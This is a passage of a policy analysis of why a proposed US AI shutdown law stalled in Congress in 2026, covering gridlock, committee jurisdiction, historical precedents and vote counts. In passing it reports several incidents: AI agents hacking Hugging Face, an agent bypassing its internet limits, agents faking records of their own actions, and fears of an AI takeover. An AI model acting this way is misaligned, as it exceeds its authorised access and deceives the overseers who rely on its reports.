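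The White House accord of 29 September carries no such threat because it is legally unenforceable, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and NDTV Profit's report on the signing. The outside auditors that the companies promised to hire might discover a dangerous model before the government does, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

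On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). A task force could help agencies share intelligence and agree quickly on a response, which would have been useful in July. But a president can't give it legal powers over private companies unless Congress has granted those powers.

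The companies' own pauses are better evidence that a law is unnecessary. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

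OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI made both decisions without an order from any official, although they must have been expensive.

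But the companies chose what to stop and when to start again. The pauses mostly concerned training, testing and a product not yet on sale, and a company might find it much harder to withdraw a model already earning billions of dollars. Competition can also make a company less willing to pause. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

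The June episode comes closest to testing voluntary restraint with a model already on sale. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. It may well have been right to refuse, but it switched the model off only when it received a legal order. Export control is the only substitute for a statute that has stopped a model within hours, and the government used it by sending a private letter, with no hearing or published criteria. People who oppose a statute because they distrust officials should find that substitute harder to accept than either House bill.

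## Gridlock in Congress: why a bill with support in both parties can stall

Gridlock is the failure of a measure that might well pass if it came to a vote. Either the measure never gets a vote, or it has a majority in the Senate but fewer than 60 votes. Gridlock differs from defeat, in which opponents vote a bill down or a committee chair shelves it because he dislikes what it would do. It also differs from running out of time, in which the Congress ends while a bill is on course to pass. Outsiders can find the three hard to tell apart, because in each case the bill may sit in committee.

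The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained part of the problem in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). If all 100 senators were ranked from the most supportive of a shutdown power to the most hostile, a bill could survive a filibuster only if the 60th senator preferred it to having no law. A bill with 55 supporters from both parties could therefore still fail. Republicans hold 53 seats in the present Senate, so even if every Democrat supported the bill, the deciding vote would belong to the 13th most favourable Republican.

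Nobody knows whether the AI Kill Switch Act has a majority in either chamber. Lieu and the twelve cosponsors he had by late October make up 3% of the House. Actual support could be far higher, because many members vote for bills they never cosponsored. But the evidence that gridlock is holding back a popular bill is weaker than it appears from polls on off-switches.

### How often bills become law

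Members of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 of them, less than 2%, became law. That percentage understates how much legislation Congress passes, because leaders fold many small bills into a few large ones.

AI bills have done no better. Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 federal bills related to AI in 2023, and one became law. The Brennan Center for Justice, which tracks a narrower set, listed about 150 in the 118th Congress, none of which became law.

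Members of the 119th Congress have introduced many AI bills and could still add more before it ends on 3 January. The American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April 2026, would combine more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast. No committee had marked it up by late November. This Congress has put some AI provisions into the defence authorization act, but its best-known separate law on AI is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent.

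Members also have very different worries about AI. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee meeting in April at which members of both parties said they were afraid of the technology. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, a third about military AI that might refuse to kill, and a fourth about energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Agreement that AI is dangerous doesn't produce a majority for any particular bill when members fear such different things. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

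### Whether H.R. 9917 has failed or is only young

The AI Kill Switch Act was 134 days old on 4 December. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also began in the summer of an election year, is a rough guide to how far a popular bill can get in that time. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved it about six weeks later, and the Senate passed it in December. House leaders then added it to a year-end spending package, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the package for reasons unrelated to the bill. The bill lapsed, its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May, eleven months after it was first introduced.

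By that standard, the AI Kill Switch Act has been slow to get a markup, though it is not late in becoming law. Cruz's bill got a markup sooner partly because he was the senior Republican on the committee that handled it, while neither Lieu nor Moran sits on House Homeland Security. The committee also probably had fewer than ten working weeks to take up the bill, because the House is usually away from Washington in August and, in election years, for most of October.

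There is little sign so far that opponents have defeated the bill. No committee has voted it down, and no chair has publicly refused to consider it. Reason reported concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face breach, which is hard to reconcile with a draft dated three days before the breach became public. If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors could reintroduce it, as Cruz and Klobuchar did with their own bill.

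### One bill and several committees

On the day Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the bill, his office's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) described the House as "set to consider" it, but the next step was up to a committee chair.

The Speaker refers each House bill according to its subject. Lieu and Moran wrote the AI Kill Switch Act as an amendment to the part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that governs CISA, so it went only to the Homeland Security Committee. This was an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs Homeland Security, does not appear to have taken a public position on the AI Kill Switch Act. He has a reason to put it behind the four Republican bills on AI and cyber threats that his committee was promoting in November, because those came from his own party and would impose much less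 on companies.

Other committees have at least as good a claim to jurisdiction over AI. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and much of the regulation of business, and Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said he would look to it for an AI bill. The House Science Committee oversees federal research and technical standards, and has its own bill on the security of AI systems, summarised in the committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*. Obernolte's whistleblower bill is before a fourth committee, Education and Workforce.

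Even Lieu's party has treated Homeland Security as a secondary committee on AI. When Hakeem Jeffries set up the Democrats' AI commission in December 2025, he made Lieu one of three co-chairs and gave two further seats to Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025). The announcement listed no such seat for the senior Democrat on Homeland Security.

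These overlaps could matter even if Garbarino scheduled a markup and his committee approved the bill. The Speaker can then refer the bill to a second committee, and a chair who wants to protect his committee's jurisdiction can ask for this. Chairs often waive the referral in return for a letter acknowledging that jurisdiction, but a chair who disliked the bill could insist on it to cause delay.

No senator appears to have introduced a companion bill. If the House passed the AI Kill Switch Act, it would probably go to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Rand Paul of Kentucky, is one of the Republicans least likely to welcome it. Paul has said he would like to abolish CISA, the agency through which the government would use the bill's emergency power. In 2025 he also objected when colleagues tried to renew, without changes, a law that encourages companies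 to share information about cyber attacks. He has not publicly opposed Lieu and Moran's bill. Senate leaders can bypass a committee, but they seldom do so for a House bill with few Republican supporters. If Paul did block the bill because he objects to CISA's powers, it would fail because the committee system gives one opponent unusual influence.

### The fight over a select committee

When several committees claim jurisdiction over a subject, the House can create a select committee, a temporary panel for that subject. Representative Jay Obernolte asked for one on AI in February 2025, but the House did not create it. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away". He denied that this was the aim.

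The same thing is happening under the Democrats. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October 2026 to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming Democratic committee leaders have been lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI and then lost a leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not given his view.

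Republican and Democratic committee leaders have resisted in the same way, so ideology is a poor explanation. A committee that gives up a subject also gives up hearings on it, some influence over companies and the chance to write an important law. No chairmanship is official until 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). But party leaders settle many questions about select committees informally in the weeks after an election and then write the decisions into the House rules in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), so the lobbying comes when it can have the most effect.

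A select committee would help only if it could act on bills. Most can investigate and make recommendations but can't send legislation to the floor. The main precedent for a stronger one is from 2002, when the House set up a select committee to write the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The panel combined recommendations from a dozen standing committees into a single text, and the House passed it about five weeks after creating the panel. President Bush and the leaders of both parties wanted a department, so the panel was mainly settling disputes over who controlled what. A panel would have a much harder time settling whether the shutdown power should exist.

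### Passing a bill in a lame-duck session

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office was already promoting the case for passing the bill in 2026. On 9 November, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". The rules allow this, but the faster procedures require far more agreement than the slower ones.

In the House, leaders can bring up a bill under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and forbids floor amendments, but the bill then needs two-thirds of those voting. The Senate's fastest route is unanimous consent, which can pass a bill in minutes but fails if a single senator objects. Otherwise, the majority leader has to file a motion to end debate, wait two days for the vote, win 60 votes, and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. The leader may have to do this twice, once to bring the bill up and once to pass it. A contested bill can therefore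 take up most of a week, and the Senate has few weeks to spare in December.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed through expedited procedures in both chambers, by unanimous consent in the Senate and under suspension of the rules in the House, where the vote was 409 to 2. The AI Kill Switch Act could pass the same way only if almost nobody in Congress opposed it strongly enough to object. It has only two Republican cosponsors, so it is unlikely to have reached that point.

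### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act had

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Websites must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, was one of the law's best-known advocates. When she was 14, a classmate used AI to make and share fake nude pictures of her and her friends. Members of Congress could meet her and hear what the law would have done for her.

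After the breach at Hugging Face, a technology company, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said publicly that the answer was to give every defender broad access to AI, according to Reason. He did not ask for a shutdown power. Laws meant to prevent disasters usually lack victims who campaign for them, because people don't know in advance that the law would save them.

The act also targeted a narrow category of conduct that hardly anyone will defend, and Meta, Google and other large platforms supported it. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which made it easy for Republicans to support. The White House has been silent on the AI Kill Switch Act, and the phrase "kill switch" causes the administration trouble abroad. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Reuters reported the day before he and Moran introduced the bill that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back against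 talk of an American technology "kill switch". Foreign governments had started to discuss such a switch after the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

The main objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act was that it could be misused, which people also say about a shutdown power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups warned that people would use the 48-hour rule to take down lawful speech. Trump gave critics another argument in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The House still passed the bill almost unanimously the next month. Fear that officials will misuse a power therefore does not always stop a bill, at least when the harm is familiar and voting against the bill would be embarrassing.

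### What the chip bills had

The three chip measures had no sympathetic victim, and Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, had fought a similar one. But they could pass as part of a must-pass bill, the annual defence authorization act. Congress has passed the act every year for half a century, as Eastland notes, so a measure inside it needs no floor time of its own and is hard to filibuster. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to combine the versions into one text.

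At that stage leaders can add measures from outside the armed services committees, but they normally want the consent of the chairs responsible for the subject. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so its chair, Tim Scott, could have kept all three measures out by withholding the approval he gave on 3 December.

Chip restrictions had failed in the same way a year earlier. Nvidia and the White House got negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Senator Jim Banks that would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Banks returned with tougher restrictions, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of them in January 2026. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's leadership and a customer suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips helped the campaign. Supporters could take advantage of the scandal because the new measures were already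 in draft. They also made concessions. One measure would have banned equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the version that leaders approved requires them to get permission instead.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Chip measures | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm in the news** | Fake nude images of teenagers | China's access to advanced chips | A break-in at a technology company |
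| **Who must comply** | People who publish the images, and websites | Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment | Developers of the largest models |
| **Committee approval** | Yes, about six weeks after first introduction | Yes, for at least one of the three | No |
| **The White House** | Strong support | Helped to defeat a similar measure in 2025 | No public position |
| **Route** | Passed by itself at the second attempt | Defence authorization act, not yet passed | None so far |

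A shutdown power could in theory be added to the defence package, since the AI Kill Switch Act is partly about cyber attacks and national security. But its supporters would have needed the consent of Garbarino in the House and probably of Paul in the Senate, as well as a text that members had examined and amended, which a markup would have given them. By 4 December leaders expected to release the final package within days, and there was no report that anyone had tried to add the power.

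The chip bills suggest that attaching a measure to a must-pass bill explains success better than having a visible victim, although two cases can't settle this. They also suggest that a first failure is normal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the chip restrictions were each dropped from a larger package late in one year, and each came back stronger the next.

### What gridlock explains, and where it needs other causes

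Gridlock and a short calendar are enough to explain why a bill from July was still in committee in December. They may also explain why Obernolte's whistleblower bill, which contains no shutdown power, has stalled.

The general causes of gridlock only partly explain what committees chose to do. The House Science Committee approved several parts of Obernolte's AI package in the summer of 2026, so Republican chairs were willing to hold votes on AI. The bills with emergency powers had only just been introduced by then, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but they had no markup in the autumn either. Committees probably treated them differently because of what they would do to companies and whether the president would object.

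Gridlock explains least about the years before 2026. Members of Congress can introduce bills without anyone's permission, so neither committee chairs nor the filibuster stopped them from proposing a shutdown power in 2023. The prospect of failure evidently did not discourage them either, since they introduced well over a hundred other AI bills in that Congress, nearly all of which died in committee. They must have been less interested in this power, or less aware that they might need it.

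The procedures matter most in combination with the other causes, because they let a few people's objections stop a bill. Senators might refuse to end debate because of preemption, loyalty to Trump or a dislike of regulation, and a chair might shelve a bill for the same reasons. If Congress decided by simple majority and had to vote on every bill, those objections would stop a bill only if at least half of either chamber shared them.

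## What could change the outcome

Objections that stop a bill in an ordinary year can lose their force after a disaster, although most disasters produce no new law. Political scientists who study why some do usually start with John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that the public and officials come to see something as a problem, specialists draft solutions, often years before anyone wants them, and elections or changes of mood alter what leaders will support. These developments happen more or less separately. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, and someone with a draft ready may get it passed. The window often closes within months because attention moves elsewhere or leaders feel they have done enough.

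In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open these windows. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He found that such events mattered most when an organised group was ready to use them. For example, earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had long been pressing for earthquake safety and no comparable group was lobbying on hurricanes.

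### Four earlier events

The table applies these ideas to four events. The count for thalidomide starts with the newspaper story that brought the drug to most Americans' attention.

| Event | Resulting statute | Days to statute | Draft before the event | Support from leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **11 September attacks, 2001** | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 | Many of its powers | President and both parties |
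| **Thalidomide story, July 1962** | Drug Amendments of 1962 | 87 | A bill already in the Senate | President, once the story broke |
| **Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021** | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 312 | A commission's recommendation | Both parties, after a delay |
| **Equifax breach, disclosed September 2017** | No general privacy law | None after nine years | No agreed text | Divided |

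Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft of what became the USA PATRIOT Act about a week after the 2001 attacks. His staff could write it that quickly because the Justice Department had wanted several of the powers for years. The Senate passed the final bill 98 to 1. Members who worried about abuse won expiration dates for some of the surveillance powers.

The 1962 drug law is a closer parallel. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced the bill in 1961, and by June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had stripped out much of it. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. President Kennedy then backed a stronger bill and signed it in October. A disaster that the United States had mostly escaped was enough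 to get the law passed.

The 1962 law also contains an explicit emergency authority. If a drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately and hold a hearing afterwards. A secretary first used this power in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The law's best-known provision requires companies to prove that a drug works, which has little to do with the danger thalidomide posed. Kefauver and his allies used the thalidomide disaster to pass measures they had already drafted.

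The pipeline case took longer, because the reporting law needed a second event and a must-pass bill. Criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in May 2021, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. A commission set up by Congress had recommended mandatory incident reports the year before, but members still had to agree on a text, and negotiators dropped the measure from the defence bill in December 2021. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, which raised fears of more cyber attacks. Congress then put it into a government funding bill, which President Biden signed two weeks after the Senate vote.

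After Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost personal data on about 147 million Americans, Congress made credit freezes free within nine months but never passed a general privacy law. The most successful attempt cleared a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but died without a floor vote, largely because of disputes over state law and private lawsuits. Republicans and some Democrats had long insisted that a federal privacy standard override state ones, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

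In the three successes, the main sponsors could agree on a text and leaders wanted it passed. The sooner both conditions were in place, the sooner the law generally passed. Public attention doesn't explain why the fourth case failed, because the public was paying attention in all four. Four cases are too few to show how often a disaster leads to a law, and any list of famous cases will include too many successes.

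### The four months after the Hugging Face breach

By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, longer than the first two laws took but less than half as long as the pipeline law took. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a draft ready and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within two days of the disclosure. The missing condition was support from leaders. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to write rules for it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

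The House also had little time to act. It was away for most of August and had only one working week after Dario Amodei's essay revived the subject on 12 September. On 15 September ten representatives, three of them Republicans, asked Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries to act before "true catastrophes occur". They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reported. The AI Kill Switch Act was not among those bills. Johnson then cancelled Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess that lasted through the midterms, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

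On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have required an off-switch in advanced models but let the companies decide whether to use it, so it contained no emergency authority. Senator Rand Paul objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One senator was able to stop this milder bill eight weeks after the breach, so the House bill has very little chance of passing by unanimous consent.

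That same day, the advocacy groups best placed to use the breach wrote to Senate leaders with the minimum they would accept in a federal law. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other groups, asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that would let states go further (ARI, 2026). It did not ask for an emergency power, although several of the groups had endorsed Lieu and Moran's bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference the next day that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside audits, Saxena reported. If Congress got the chance to legislate, it could pass those measures without the shutdown power.

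On 8 October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said developers should have to maintain a kill switch and that he hoped to "get something done" in the lame-duck session, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The FRONTIER Act is before his committee, but he was talking about the kill switch and did not say who should be able to order its use.

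A run of outages that affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in mid-November might have become a second focusing event, as the Ukraine invasion did for the pipeline law. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had found no cyber attack or operation by a foreign state. He and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified on 18 November to the House Homeland Security Committee, where the AI Kill Switch Act is waiting (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The outages worried people but, without evidence that AI had caused them, gave the committee little reason to take up the bill.

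### Incidents that would make a better case

Deaths would attract the most attention and give the public the identifiable victims that the Hugging Face breach lacked. But a death does not by itself suggest that an official needed a power to stop the model. If the developer switched it off within an hour, families would probably ask for compensation and prosecutors would look for negligence. Bills for that purpose already exist. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, for example, would let victims of hacking sue the companies that develop or operate AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has already argued that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging attack, an argument he could repeat after a disaster.

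If an AI system seized computers and resisted being turned off, the case for requiring off-switches would be much stronger. The incident would answer an objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who told NBC News that AI systems can't yet do this, according to Giella. Gates thinks Congress should require monitoring and that talk of kill switches reveals "how nontechnical various people are". The incident would do less to support a power to order the use of off-switches, because an order can't help if the developer is already trying to stop the model and failing.

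The case for explicit emergency authority would be strongest if a company could stop a dangerous model and refused. If Sacks's account of the June episode is right, Anthropic was such a company until the export-control letter arrived. But the letter worked, so officials could conclude that they didn't need a statute. A refusal would strengthen the case more if the letter failed. A court could also remove this substitute for a statute by ruling, in the Anthropic customer's lawsuit, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The next secretary would then have much less to threaten a company with. But the judge might never decide the question, since the department has withdrawn the directive.

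Some incidents would probably lead to executive action rather than new legislation. If Chinese or Russian hackers took over an American model, the president could use sanctions and export law, which Congress wrote with foreign threats in mind. Agencies can also act on industries they already regulate. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration used existing powers to order pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. Congress still passed its own law, partly because the agency's order covered only pipelines.

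The public would also have to know what had happened. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the evidence could be less reliable next time. According to MeriTalk, reviewers found that the agents had successfully faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. If experts spent a month arguing about whether a model or a human hacker was responsible, Congress could lose much of the time in which it might be willing to act.

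The Associated Press reported that Amodei wrote in September of his worry that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He gave no probability. The six to twelve months run from March to September 2027, in the new Congress's first year, so legislators who take the worry seriously would want to agree on a bill's text before then.

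### The vote count in the new Congress

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November, which gives them 56. They will also have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races uncalled at the start of December. A House bill needs 218 votes if everyone attends, so one could pass without Republican votes even if 41 Democrats opposed it.

A united Democratic Party would need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, compared with 13 now. Four is realistic. Kennedy has tried to pass an off-switch bill, Hawley has written a testing bill, and John Thune and Ted Cruz spent part of September negotiating a draft bill that included a power to block unsafe models. But none of them has promised to vote for a Democratic bill, and Cruz wants federal law to displace state rules.

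Overriding a veto is much harder.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass the House** | 218 | At least 259 | 0 |
| **End debate in the Senate** | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| **Override a veto in the House** | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| **Override a veto in the Senate** | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If every member votes and no Democrat defects, overriding a veto would take a quarter of Senate Republicans and more than a sixth of House Republicans voting against their own president. The election may also have removed some of the Republicans most likely to break with the president. In Pennsylvania alone, Democrats beat four Republican incumbents in swing districts, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Susan Collins of Maine, who co-wrote the 2010 bill on presidential powers in a cyber emergency, lost her Senate seat.

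The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is the best available list of House Republicans who might support a shutdown power. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among its 26 founding members, and Moran, one of the three chairs, is the eighth. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House helped block a Republican's AI safety bill in February. Even if all eight returned in January and voted to override a veto, a much larger commitment than joining a caucus, Democrats could need 23 more Republicans.

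The caucus could matter more after an incident. It plans to bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members quickly, and to endorse existing bipartisan bills, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). The caucus is close to the organised group that Birkland thought an event needed, and that Congress lacked in July.

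A veto is not certain. Before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", NPR reported. He later told the *New York Times* that Democrats would "have to come to us" and that he was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). In the lame-duck session he may not need a formal veto to block a bill. If Congress adjourns for good within ten days of sending him a bill, not counting Sundays, it dies unless he signs it, and Congress cannot override him.

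### What voters were asking for

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Three-quarters would oppose one in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centres.

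Much of this anger was about data centres. In an August survey of 1,000 adults described by TPM, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Voters may well want tougher rules on AI models too, since most think AI will do more harm than good. But a member of Congress could respond to these results without acting on the shutdown power.

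On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change how the federal government issues permits for energy projects and protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Lower electricity bills are a much more obvious benefit to voters than preparation for a rare emergency.

### The sponsors' plans for 2027

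If the AI Kill Switch Act lapses in January, Lieu will be able to argue for it from inside the Democratic leadership. Broadband Breakfast reported that he is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. The two bills could compete for attention, or he could combine them, which would expose the simpler bill to all the disputes over the larger one.

Lori Trahan may advance her rewritten FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. A Democratic committee could approve it on party lines, and the House could pass it. But the bill would reach the Senate without Obernolte, its most useful Republican advocate, who has a graduate degree in AI and has spent more than a year building support for it.

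Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 with its off-switch requirement, joins the House in January. His published agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them, but apparently no shutdown power. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and create an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

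The current situation in Congress looks more like the aftermath of the Equifax breach than that of thalidomide. Congress strengthened drug law after thalidomide, but it never agreed on a comprehensive data security law after Equifax. Many members now want to act on AI, but they have at least half a dozen bills. If one of these bills is numbered between H.R. 1 and H.R. 10 in January, that would be one sign that party leaders have chosen it, because the House majority traditionally reserves those numbers for its priorities.

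Investigations could deepen Democrats' distrust of Homeland Security and Commerce, the two departments that would hold the emergency power. Democrats have signalled that they may look into Homeland Security's independence, according to NPR. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, Lau and colleagues report. If Democrats spend 2027 accusing both departments of misconduct, they will find it awkward to give either one a new emergency power. One compromise would be to give the power an expiry date, as the PATRIOT Act did for some of its provisions. Another would be to require a judge to confirm each order within a few days.

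### Which changes would matter most

The table ranks five possible changes by how much of the obstacle to a statute each would remove.

| Change | Obstacle it removes | What would show it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Presidential support** | The veto, and Republicans' fear of crossing Trump | A formal White House statement supporting a bill, or a White House draft that names an official and a trigger |
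| **2. A worse incident** | Leaders' reluctance to act | A company publicly refuses a government request to stop a model, and a committee schedules a markup within weeks |
| **3. A must-pass bill** | Lack of floor time, and some of the risk of a veto | The power appears in the defence bill's text, or in a government funding bill |
| **4. A settlement on preemption** | Deadlock over the broader bills | Obernolte or Cruz signs on to a text with an agreed clause on state law |
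| **5. Industry endorsement** | Fear of a lobbying campaign | A large developer supports the emergency section of a particular bill |

Presidential support comes first because it would reduce the number of Republicans needed from as many as 31 to none in the House, and from as many as 11 to four in the Senate. It is also more plausible than Trump's comments in September suggest. In April he told Fox Business that there "should be" government oversight of AI, including a kill switch, but did not explain who would control it, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026). He might accept a power held by his own cabinet more readily than he would accept audits or licences. But Democrats would have more reason to worry about such a power if he asked for it.

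A worse incident ranks second. It could bring about most of the other changes, including persuading the president to change his mind, but it is unpredictable and might lead only to another improvised order. Without such an incident, a must-pass bill is the most practical route, and Trump would find it politically difficult to veto a whole defence bill over one section. He vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it left websites' legal protections in place, but Congress overrode him.

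But such a bill can't carry a measure that one party strongly opposes. For example, an attempt to attach a moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the moratorium "a poison pill" and promised to block it, Lima-Strong reported. Paul could still obstruct the AI Kill Switch Act. He will lose his committee chairmanship in January, but if he stays on the committee as its senior Republican, leaders might still want his consent.

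A settlement on preemption would mainly help the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, and an AI incident could bring one about. Congress argued for more than a decade about an oil-spill liability law, partly over whether it should override state laws. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress rejected preemption, and the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 let states keep stricter rules.

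States could push Congress to act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. In September Oregon's governor ordered her state to consider a kill switch for some of the AI systems it buys, MeriTalk reported. If several states gave their own officials the power to shut down models, developers might ask Congress for a single federal power.

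Industry endorsement ranks last because companies have not openly fought the emergency power, so there is less opposition for it to remove. It would still help persuade Republican senators who doubt that a shutdown law is workable. Anthropic could easily test this by endorsing one of the two House bills or publishing the amendments that would win its support.
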